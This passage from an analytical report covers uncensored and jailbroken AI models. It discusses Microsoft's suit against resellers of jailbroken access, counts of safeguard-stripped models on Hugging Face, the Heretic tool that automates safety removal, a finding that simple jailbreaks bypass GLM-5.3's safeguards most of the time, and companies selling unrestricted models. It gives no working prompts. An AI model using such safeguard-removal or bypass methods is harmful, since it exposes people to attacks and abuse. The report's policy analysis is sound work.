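In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. It has not announced their outcome, and by early December 2026 neither the company nor the press had reported a final judgment, a criminal charge or an arrest. Microsoft's list of its disruptions, which runs to June 2026, includes the seizure but no later result. The list also includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for people connected with two phishing services, so the lack of a similar entry for this case may well mean that nothing comparable has happened.

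The civil case could also have ended without attracting any coverage, since a court can enter a default judgment when defendants never respond. One earlier suit against unnamed defendants ended roughly like that. Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* records that, after a magistrate's recommendation in May 2021, the court granted default judgment on five claims and made a March 2020 injunction permanent. Such a judgment keeps the seized addresses out of the defendants' hands, but it sets little precedent because nobody has argued the other side. Collecting damages from someone in Iran would also be difficult.

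### Without stolen keys

The lawsuit's claims would apply most easily to other sellers who use stolen credentials. If the grey-market key behind Trim's Claude-based scanner was stolen and Trim knew it, Anthropic could bring much the same computer-fraud claim, but it would first have to identify Trim.

When a seller pays for an account and resells jailbroken access, unauthorised access would be harder to prove because the developer let that person in. But the developer would have a contract to enforce, which Microsoft did not have with the people in Storm-2139. Microsoft's standard agreement forbids customers to work around technical limits or rent the service to others. Microsoft sued for breach of contract in a 2026 case over certificates that make software look trustworthy, in which the defendants had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts, according to Internet Cases' *Computer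 Crime*. xAI could presumably try the same against the operators of Kriminal if they agreed to Grok's terms.

Someone who only posts a prompt has not entered anyone's computer, used a stolen credential or drained a customer's account, so the claims of computer fraud, trespass and interference do not apply, nor does the racketeering claim as Microsoft framed it. A trademark claim also does not apply unless the post misuses the company's name. Only the trafficking ban might still apply, and a court would have to accept that a piece of text is a tool primarily designed to defeat a lock on copyrighted software.

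The case against Yuen comes closest to testing whether supplying a tool is enough for liability. Microsoft says that Yuen kept a version of the relay software in a public repository, and it names Yuen only in the trafficking and racketeering claims. But it also alleges that Yuen had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so even this case would not be a clean test. The claims against the person in Illinois might have provided another test, but Microsoft dropped them.

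Courts have occasionally restricted teaching as well as hacking. The 2014 malware case ended with a $750,000 judgment against two men and an order barring them from teaching others to write and send malware, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft Gets $750,000 in Malware Suit*. The order followed a finding that they were liable for targeting Microsoft's customers, so it offers little support for silencing someone who has only published a jailbreak.

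Uncensored models resemble this case even less. If Sophos is right that Luciferus is a version of Qwen, its seller used a file that Alibaba had published, so Alibaba would have no break-in or customers' losses to sue over. The seller doesn't use Alibaba's name, so Alibaba couldn't object to that either, and any claim for breach of licence would depend on what Alibaba's terms forbid.

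## Uncensored models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has the largest public stock of uncensored models, which sellers need when they give up on jailbreaking closed ones. Researchers have counted between about 6,500 and 12,000 on the site, depending on the date and the method. Hugging Face's rules forbid some of these models, but its known removals are few and hard to explain. Nobody has measured what a consistent removal policy would do. Many people assume that removing more models would be futile because so many copies exist, which may be true of a single deletion.

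### How researchers counted

10a Labs ran the largest keyword search, using 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese. It also went through everything published by 15 makers it already knew. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them and discarded 5,367 as irrelevant. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed redistributions, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets.

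That makes 2.35 redistributions per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. But people copy some makers' work far more than others'. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that maker the average drops to 1.9. 10a Labs gives no figure for originals that nobody copied, and there could be many.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) ran a similar search with an earlier cut-off, 9 September 2025, and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files), about 0.4% of the site at the time, from 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who downloads the same file onto ten rented machines is counted ten times.

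*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looks for uncensored models whose descriptions don't mention safety removal. The researchers started with 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored and traced their family relationships. If someone retrains an uncensored model on harmful material, for example, the result is probably uncensored too. Software trained on such links flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models in the family tree. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models at random, and all of them fitted the paper's definition of uncensored. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could be up to about 3.5%, so the sorting seems sound.

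The definition is more of a problem because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had refusal training. One of these, an early release from Mistral, had more than 19 million downloads. Adding it to Sokhansanj's total would raise that total by 44%, so the download figures in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are a poor measure of demand for deliberately altered models.

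Keyword searches miss uncensored models that lack a telltale label, and they can also pick up models that aren't uncensored. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could describe a model with its refusals intact. 10a Labs did not measure the precision of GPT-5's sorting (what share of the models it flagged were uncensored) or its recall (what share of the uncensored models it caught). 10a Labs also counted repositories, so the same model in two formats can appear twice.

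Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 models were tagged as uncensored in July 2026. Four months earlier, 10a Labs had found nearly twice as many uncensored models. These totals can't be used to show a trend, because tags are optional and 10a Labs searched for much more than tags.

A raw count also gives every model the same weight. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion. These models are far less capable than the best open-weight ones. A few uncensored versions of a model like GLM-5.3 probably add more to an attacker's capabilities than thousands of small role-play models.

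### What the models will do

Sokhansanj put 50 requests to 20 uncensored models and five ordinary ones. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 marked the answers, and in a check of 300, its marks for whether the model had complied differed from Sokhansanj's about once. For requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a scam, compliance was almost zero among the ordinary models and more than 75% among the uncensored ones.

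The overall averages are less informative, partly because some requests are unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests, so safeguards on open-weight models vary a good deal to begin with. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test didn't measure whether the advice would work. The results do show that the "uncensored" label is unreliable in both directions, because models with that label still refused or botched a fifth of the requests.

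It is harder to establish what people build with the models. The 10a Labs survey classed 411 of the 1,643 public software projects it covered, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. That category includes anything designed for hacking, so a tool for authorised security testing could easily end up there. There was no benign category, so a harmless writing aid could only count as ambiguous. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), or roughly seven each, so most had very little visible following.

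*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 229 such projects and 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. At least one of the websites was a business. It reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

### Rules and removals

Hugging Face bans content that generates malicious code or breaks into systems. Such content is "subject to immediate action", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hugging Face may delete the files or suspend the account. It may also act against material that its list of banned content doesn't cover, and ConductAtlas points out that the clause contains no criteria for doing so and no commitment to give notice.

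Another clause would prohibit much more if Hugging Face applied it literally. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals does roughly the opposite. Thousands of these models are still up, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't read the clause that way. ConductAtlas also lists the clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may be narrower than its wording suggests.

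According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Hugging Face doesn't try to stop people from publishing uncensored models and steps in only when a user reports one. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets everyone see the complaint, but it also warns the uploader and probably deters people who don't want to accuse a stranger in public. Hugging Face says that when it judges a model, it considers where the model came from, how its developers have handled it and how people have used it.

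In an early case, how the model was used seems to have mattered most. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained an EleutherAI model on posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board, named it GPT-4chan, and used automated accounts to post its output on the same board. Hugging Face first kept the model available with warnings but removed the demo that let visitors try it in a browser. After an outcry from researchers, it blocked downloads, though copies continued to circulate elsewhere. The original model had no safeguards for Kilcher to remove, but the case showed that Hugging Face would withdraw a model because of how it behaved.

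Hugging Face's later decisions are harder to understand. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited rules against impersonation and political use, which seem to apply to the Biden models too.

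The largest account known to have disappeared belonged to the redistributor that had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. It disappeared after 10a Labs had collected data, and 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner left.

The model for offensive hacking that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 was a version of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker found that its maker still offered another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, which required visitors to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of a different model. A version of GLM-5.3 from another account was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Those statements look like a clearer breach of the policy than a label such as "unrestricted". If Hugging Face acts only on reports, the most likely explanation for its removing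 only the first model is that nobody complained about the others.

Hugging Face acts quickly when a violation is obvious. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outside researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November and found five with hidden malware, at least two of which posed as uncensored models. Hugging Face disabled all five, which had been downloaded 2,428 times, but one copy stayed up on Ollama, a rival catalogue. If one outsider can scan the whole site, Hugging Face could presumably search it for models whose descriptions advertise attacks. It seems to have chosen not to, or at least not to act on what it finds.

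Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder". Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026, so new rules can't explain the October removal. Moderation might become stricter once the deal closes, because Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face does, but Nvidia also sells the hardware that people use to run these models.

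### What the law requires of a host

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what its users upload as long as the host doesn't know that a particular item is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal material, and a report counts as knowledge if it makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users upload.

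This procedure works for illegal content, but most uncensored models probably aren't illegal. No general EU rule forbids publishing a text model that answers every question, so a host has to do very little when someone reports only that a model has no safeguards. Complaints about sexual images have a stronger legal basis. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 France's high commissioner for children referred the site to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service over tools that produced fake nudes.

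The Act also requires hosts to apply their own terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way and to tell affected users in the EU why they removed something. A maker whose model was removed while near-identical ones stayed up could complain that the terms were applied unevenly, and Hugging Face's policy mentions an outside body for settling such disputes. An outsider who wants to know why the other models stayed up has no equivalent right to an explanation.

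American law requires less of hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of material that someone else provided, and separately protects hosts that remove material in good faith. Hugging Face can therefore leave an uncensored model up or take it down with little fear of a civil suit. It is still unclear how far this protection extends to AI models. A user-uploaded file fits the statute well, but a host that runs the model on its own computers and delivers the answers has arguably helped to create them.

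Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. Hugging Face has a formal process for copyright complaints. If the uploader objects, the complainant has 14 business days to go to court. A company that owns rights in a model therefore has a much better chance of getting an altered version removed than a security expert who thinks it is dangerous.

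The EU's AI Act generally does not make someone who removes a model's safeguards responsible for the altered model. The Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider. But under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, while training such a model costs millions.

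Even a maker who crossed the threshold would mostly have to provide documentation and a copyright policy, and only for the modification. Duties to assess and reduce dangers apply to the most powerful models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk.

### Whether takedowns work

10a Labs concludes that removing original models "does not meaningfully reduce availability". It infers this from the number of copies and the separate accounts that hold them, but it did not follow any model through a takedown. Researchers could do so by recording a model's copies, downloads and uses before and after the takedown, then comparing the change with that in similar models that stayed up.

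When the redistributor vanished, someone could have checked, for each of the 936 models, whether another compressed version remained and whether its downloads rose to offset the loss. 10a Labs says only that the copies persist.

Copies can keep a model available after one deletion, but they may not protect it from a host that wants it gone. All 8,164 redistributions in the survey were also on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could delete them along with the original. It would have to find them first, but this looks feasible, since 10a Labs could trace about 94% of entries to their model family from public descriptions, and Hugging Face also has the files.

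Copies on other sites are a more serious obstacle. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that 33% of its uncensored models had also spread to five other leading platforms, which means two-thirds had not reached any of the five. If Hugging Face had made a determined effort to remove those models, there might have been no copies left on any major platform, though plenty of people would still have had them on their own computers.

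The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for a mass deletion comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. A reporter later checked a list of the deleted models against Hugging Face, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found about 5,000 of them there. Roughly one in ten had therefore reappeared on the most obvious alternative site. Others may have gone to smaller sites or private groups, and the 5,000 could well be the ones people most wanted. Still, the comparison suggests that a mass deletion can make most of the deleted models harder to find, and that this one would have worked better if Hugging Face had refused them too.

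As long as a developer's official release is online, anyone with a safety-removal tool can make a new uncensored version. This is a better reason to doubt takedowns than the existence of copies. A takedown only briefly delays people who can use such a tool. Others would have to wait for someone to publish a replacement, which would probably happen soon for a popular model.

On balance, deleting an uncensored model while its copies stay up is close to pointless. Deleting the model, its copies and any re-uploads would probably deter a fair number of casual users, though how many is a guess.

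### The case for leaving models up

Part of the case for uncensored models is that they can help security teams respond to attacks. In July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards, in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) urged security teams to set up an open-weight model in advance. Both the incident and the advice support open weights more than uncensored versions, but a team whose model refuses to help in the middle of an attack has no time to remove the safeguards itself.

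Weidmann, who made the safety-removal tool, says most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* ("Hugging Face revealed to be hosting cyberattack models"). Weidmann has an interest in saying so, and no survey has established it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about mass distribution but accepts that the models help professionals investigate weaknesses.

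Another argument is that official releases are sometimes barely safer than uncensored versions. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but their finding fits AISI's experience with the previous version. If they are right, the model that Hugging Face removed in October gave attackers only a little more than the official version, which it left up. The main gain would have been the convenience of a model that complies without any tricks.

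Public hosting also makes uncensored models easier to study. All of the surveys above relied on searching Hugging Face, and researchers would know much less about these models if their makers moved to private chat groups. This benefit justifies leaving models up only if somebody acts on what the researchers learn.

Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models were "certainly problematic". Arditi, whose research helped make them possible, would like users to be able to adapt a model's restrictions without removing nearly all of them. That might satisfy many of the people who just want fewer refusals, but it wouldn't help a security tester whose work the remaining restrictions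 forbid.

The case for keeping uncensored models on Hugging Face seems much stronger for general-purpose models than for those that their makers advertise for attacks. Legitimate testers can tolerate having to apply for access to models advertised for attacks.

### Authors, redistributors or listings

Hugging Face could ban the people who make uncensored models. There are at least 1,055 of these makers, and the 22 most prolific made 31% of the originals. Banning those 22 would leave the other originals in place, along with existing copies of all the models. It would slow the supply of new models, at least until the makers opened new accounts. It would also hurt safety researchers, who use altered models to study how refusals work and how to make them harder to remove.

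There are fewer redistributors to act against. The three largest accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them describes itself as part of the same team as another, so there may have been only two operations. With one account gone, the remaining two still account for 40%. But these accounts also convert other models. One has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364, or about 1.4%, were uncensored. (10a Labs gives 6%, which doesn't match its own totals.) Closing that account would remove more than 25,000 other models, many of them presumably used by people who can't afford powerful computers. Deleting only the 364 would remove the same uncensored models and leave the rest available.

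The compressed copies may matter less than 10a Labs believes. Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. If so, most people download the full-size versions, and acting against redistributors would miss them. But Sokhansanj also found that a single account, the largest redistributor in the 10a Labs data, had 21.5% of all downloads. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% figure, which is probably too low because Sokhansanj took the labels from descriptions rather than from the files.

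Sokhansanj also found that models from five accounts made up 60.6% of all downloads, and models from 20 accounts made up 85.8%. A simpler approach may therefore be to review models in order of popularity. A host could then cover most downloads by checking a small number of accounts, whatever role each one plays.

Search results and default listings may have more influence than either group. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a catalogue from which users can download a model with a single command. 10a Labs found that 43% of the projects in its survey mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. 30% of the projects use the same family of uncensored models, mainly because it is in Ollama's catalogue by default. The number of new projects also began to rise in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before the automated safety-removal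 tool appeared. Interest in running AI at home was growing at the same time, so Ollama may not explain all of the increase.

Removing a model from search results or a default catalogue does not delete the file. A researcher or tester who knows its name can still download it, and a novelist can follow a link from a forum. Delisting would mostly affect people who search for "uncensored" to see what comes up, including the many who only want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them. Criminals with any experience would hardly notice. Hugging Face can also require visitors to log in and accept conditions before downloading, as the maker of the GLM-5.3 versions already does for one of them. This adds some friction and leaves a record, although a false name would defeat it.

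Hugging Face and Ollama can each remove models only from their own platform. A model removed from one remains easy to download from the other unless the two companies act together, and neither has announced any arrangement to do so.

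## Heretic: a safety-removal tool and Meta's licence notice

Deleting an uncensored model does little good if anyone can quickly make another from the official release. Heretic, a free program that the German programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025, automates safety removal. Within months it accounted for more than half of the new uncensored models on Hugging Face. In May 2026 Meta sent the project a legal notice about altered versions of its Llama models, and the project withdrew them, but the tool stayed public. Registered companies openly sell access to uncensored models, including at least one made with Heretic.

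### Whether Heretic caused the surge

10a Labs found that developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. None of the original models published in October 2025 were made with Heretic, but 132 (55.5%) of those published in November were, as were 54% of those published in early 2026.

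The timing suggests that Heretic contributed to the increase, but it can't account for all of it. If its share stayed near 54% throughout, people were also publishing about 155 originals a month without it, roughly 75% more than the earlier average. Something else was also raising output, perhaps better open-weight models or growing interest in running AI at home. On these figures, Heretic accounts for at most three-quarters of the rise, and less if some of its users would otherwise have used another method.

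The labels are incomplete, however. Across the whole survey, 21% of originals carry no sign of the method used, and a further 17% show only that the maker edited the parameters, without naming a tool. Some of these may have been made with Heretic. The survey may also overrepresent Heretic, because a keyword search more easily finds models with a well-known tool's name in the title. The 22-month average could also hide growth that had already begun by October.

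In November, when Heretic was brand new, about 106 of the month's originals came from other methods or had no label, slightly more than the old monthly average. The evidence is limited, but Heretic seems to have added models at first rather than replacing ones people would have made anyway. It probably caused most of the rise.

Heretic also seems to have drawn in new people. The survey's count of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 after the release, or about 92 newcomers a month, compared with 29 before. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used retraining methods, even though Heretic's users had less time to publish a second. One maker modified models from 72 families in 79 days.

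Weidmann gave much larger figures to the Financial Times, in an investigation that The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann said that by late May people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The 10a Labs data imply only about 820 original models by early March. Rapid growth in the spring might explain the gap, or Weidmann may have counted copies.

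### User control and ease of use

On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) reported Weidmann's death. Weidmann had compared AI models to search engines because both process and retrieve information, and saw criminals' use of them as no more surprising than their use of other tools. Weidmann worried more about concentrated power, and told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only governments and big companies have unrestricted models.

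The usual reply is that the tool lets less skilled people remove safety features. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that this once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. In April, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of uncensored models. Representative Andy Ogles was frightened by how readily available such things were on "kind of the black market". NPR notes that they are available on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public sites.

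The two sides largely agree on the facts. Weidmann's argument depends on the method being easy to use, since a method that only specialists can follow gives control only to specialists. They disagree about whether it is good for more people to have that control, and the answer depends on what the model can do. Weidmann has the better case when the model is small and mostly writes stories, but the case is much weaker for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because the people whose systems are attacked never chose to take the risk.

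Both sides may also overrate what Heretic changed for a casual user. Thousands of uncensored models were available before its release, and downloading one takes less effort than making one. The tool matters more for models that have just come out. Weidmann claimed to have removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### Meta's notice

Public accounts of Meta's notice give little detail and seem to rest on the project's own statement. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Meta sent the notice by email and objected to the project's use of Llama derivatives. The project then removed its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *heretic has been served a legal notice by meta inc* reports that the project complied with some bitterness and called the way Meta created Llama legally and ethically questionable.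 Meta faces lawsuits over this. It is unclear whether Meta relied on copyright, breach of its licence, or both.

The notice apparently didn't demand that the project withdraw the tool. The record industry's 2020 complaint about youtube-dl, by contrast, targeted the video-downloading program itself. Meta would have found it harder to object to Heretic's code than to the altered models, because an altered Llama model consists largely of numbers that Meta produced, while a program that can alter many companies' models need not contain anything of Meta's.

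GitHub, which hosts the code, did not appear to want to remove it either. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and on the whole benefits security researchers. Meta declined to comment for the same article. A person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

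The notice can't have done much to limit access to uncensored Llama models. It did not affect the versions in other people's repositories, and Financial Times reporters used Heretic to make a new one from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

The notice may have had more effect on the project's plans. At the end of May, Weidmann told NPR about work to keep the tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face began removing uncensored models. On 28 November 2026, Weidmann archived the project, which leaves the code readable but closes it to further changes. Because Heretic is free software, others could copy the code and continue developing it, and they have. By then, a legal threat or an appeal to the original author would no longer have stopped development.

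### Licences as a lever

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still attach conditions to their use. The Llama 4 terms, as reproduced in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue, forbid impersonating people, generating fake reviews, and using Llama with other tools designed for unlawful content. Since Llama 3.2 (2024), Meta's acceptable use policy has also forbidden users from deliberately removing safety measures or helping others do so. Making an uncensored version of a recent Llama model therefore breaks the policy, even if the maker only wants help writing a novel. Meta may end the licence over any breach and require the user to delete the model, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*.

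Licence terms differ between versions of Llama. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Llama 3.1 dropped a clause banning the use of Llama to improve other language models, so blending Llama with a rival's model could breach the earlier licence but not the later one. Before acting against an altered model, Meta would therefore have to establish which version its maker started from. Under Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, people also own the changes they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original.

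Many other developers use permissive licences, which let people use, alter and sell a model for almost any purpose as long as they keep the original notices. A developer who has chosen such a licence has no grounds under it to object when someone removes the refusals. Supporters of open source regard this freedom as its main purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, argues in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta should not call Llama open source.

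Even perfect enforcement by Meta would leave most uncensored models online. In the 10a Labs survey, 57% of uncensored models derived from Western ones, and about half of those, or roughly 30% of the total, derived from Llama. Another 38% derived from Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese-derived share of new uncensored models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled near half. Makers seem to choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to get, and those who use Llama could switch to another model if Meta became strict.

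In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a licence that Chan (2026) calls "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. If that description is accurate, Meta could not send a notice like the one in May to someone who removed Muse Glimmer's refusals.

A more basic doubt is whether anyone owns a model's parameters. American copyright protects original works by human authors. People write the training code and choose the data, but an automated process sets the parameters, which are billions of numbers, and no court is known to have decided whether copyright covers them. A developer could argue that the numbers reflect its staff's creative choices, or compare them to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though software translated it from the programmer's code. Opponents would answer that nobody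 at the company chose any particular number, and that effort and expense alone don't earn copyright. Meta avoids the issue in its licence by granting permission under its "intellectual property or other rights".

Whether copyright protects a model determines whom its licence can bind. If it does, Meta could act against anyone who copied an altered model without permission, and could use the formal complaints process that Hugging Face and other hosts already run. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and someone who downloads a redistributed copy may never have agreed to Meta's terms. In practice, a model developer may not need to win the copyright argument. The Heretic project backed down after an email, and a volunteer has little reason to fight one of the world's richest companies in court over a file that others can recreate in minutes.

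*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that at least 25.5% of the uncensored models behind the applications it studied were used in breach of their licences. This is a minimum, but most of the models may still have been used within their licences. The breaches give developers grounds to act in many cases, though a breach need have nothing to do with safety. For example, running a paid service on a model licensed for non-commercial use is a breach even if the service is harmless. Licences also depend on the developer's willingness to enforce them, and a company that wants its model to spread has reasons to be lenient.

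### Companies that sell uncensored models openly

Venice, the company that commissioned the Mistral-based model with 73 redistributed versions, offers 144 models. They include mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and uncensored ones for general use, role-play and sexual images. Venice has also offered a version of the Chinese model GLM-4.7 Flash made with Heretic, so a hobbyist tool's output has become a commercial product. When 10a Labs checked, Venice's general uncensored model cost 20 cents per million tokens of input, or very roughly 750,000 words. Answers cost extra, but a light user could still pay far less than a Luciferus subscriber.

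Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, targets businesses. Its homepage, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as security testers, content moderation teams, AI researchers, and defence and government users. Moderators may need thousands of realistic examples of abuse to train a filter, and most models refuse to write them. At the end of August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the usual refusals. GLM-5.3's licence permits commercial reuse, according to *Cybersecurity & Protection*, so its developer has little basis to object. Other uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 were already free to download, so customers are paying mainly for Abliteration.ai to run the model for them.

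The company's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers can write rules that allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or pass it to a person, and can keep a log of each decision. These controls are useful to a hospital that wants to keep patients' details out of a model, or to a firm that doesn't trust all its employees, but they offer outsiders little protection from the customer. In one of the homepage's own examples, the system allows a request for working attack code because it matches a policy for authorised testing. The customer sets that policy, so a criminal could write the same rule.

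Abliteration.ai also keeps no record of requests or answers by default. Security testers have good reason to want this, since their prompts may describe a client's unfixed flaws. But without records, the company would have little to examine if the police asked about an attack, and would be less likely to notice one.

Some limits apply to every customer. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports a spokesperson's claim that the models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video. If this is true, the company can refuse requests when it wants to, and its willingness to help with attacks on computers is a business decision.

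Critics accept that mainstream models refuse too much. Wright sees a real problem behind customers' complaints about Anthropic's Fable 5, but calls it reckless to respond by removing safeguards altogether. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen called the new model a "nightmare scenario" that would start a grey market in similar products. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found it alarming that US companies could sell "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Wright found no federal rule requiring developers to build in particular safeguards. A voluntary scheme for testing new models, introduced in August, exempted open-source ones.

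The company followed with a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, on 23 October. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites, and some governments and businesses had taken their sites offline while they fixed the flaws. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, considers this the worst possible moment for the release. But defenders also badly needed a model that week that would examine attack code without refusing. The company has published no breakdown of its customers, so outsiders can't tell whether attackers or defenders benefited more.

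Regulating the companies that run these models may be more promising than enforcing licences. *Guardrails under test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, calls for extending obligations along the supply chain to such companies. Lawmakers could, for instance, require them to check customers' identities before offering help with attacks, and to keep records for a limited time. Abliteration.ai has a known address and customers with accounts, so a regulator could enforce this without tracing anyone through a crime forum. Genuine testers would lose some privacy and convenience. Attackers could still run smaller uncensored models at home, but to run the largest ones they would need their own expensive computers or a seller willing to break the law.

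## Bans on AI tools made for abuse imagery and nudification

Most uncensored text models are legal, and so are the tools that make them. Lawmakers have been much stricter with image tools made for sexual abuse. In April 2026 Britain created two offences of making or supplying such a tool, and an EU ban began to apply on 2 December. Almost nobody has a good reason to want these tools, so a ban is easy to defend. The same wording would work badly for general text models because, depending on which test lawmakers copied, it would either miss most uncensored models or cover a great deal of harmless software.

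### Child-abuse image generators in British law

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it did not ban the models that offenders had altered to produce them. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 describes offenders who retrain ordinary models for this purpose and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found one web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

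Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, an electronic file or a service, so the offence can cover a whole model, a small add-on that changes what a model produces, or paid access to either. The maximum sentence is five years.

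The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool. It doesn't cover an ordinary image model that an offender misuses, and the government says it will not criminalise AI developers. The Act doesn't specify how a court should establish the purpose. Training data would often show it, since retraining a model on abuse imagery is a deliberate act. Purpose would be harder to establish for a model that someone had altered to produce sexual images of any kind.

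As the section is written, people accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Prosecutors do not have to prove that they knew. Someone who made or adapted the tool can't use this defence, presumably because they could hardly be unaware of its purpose. A separate defence covers people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

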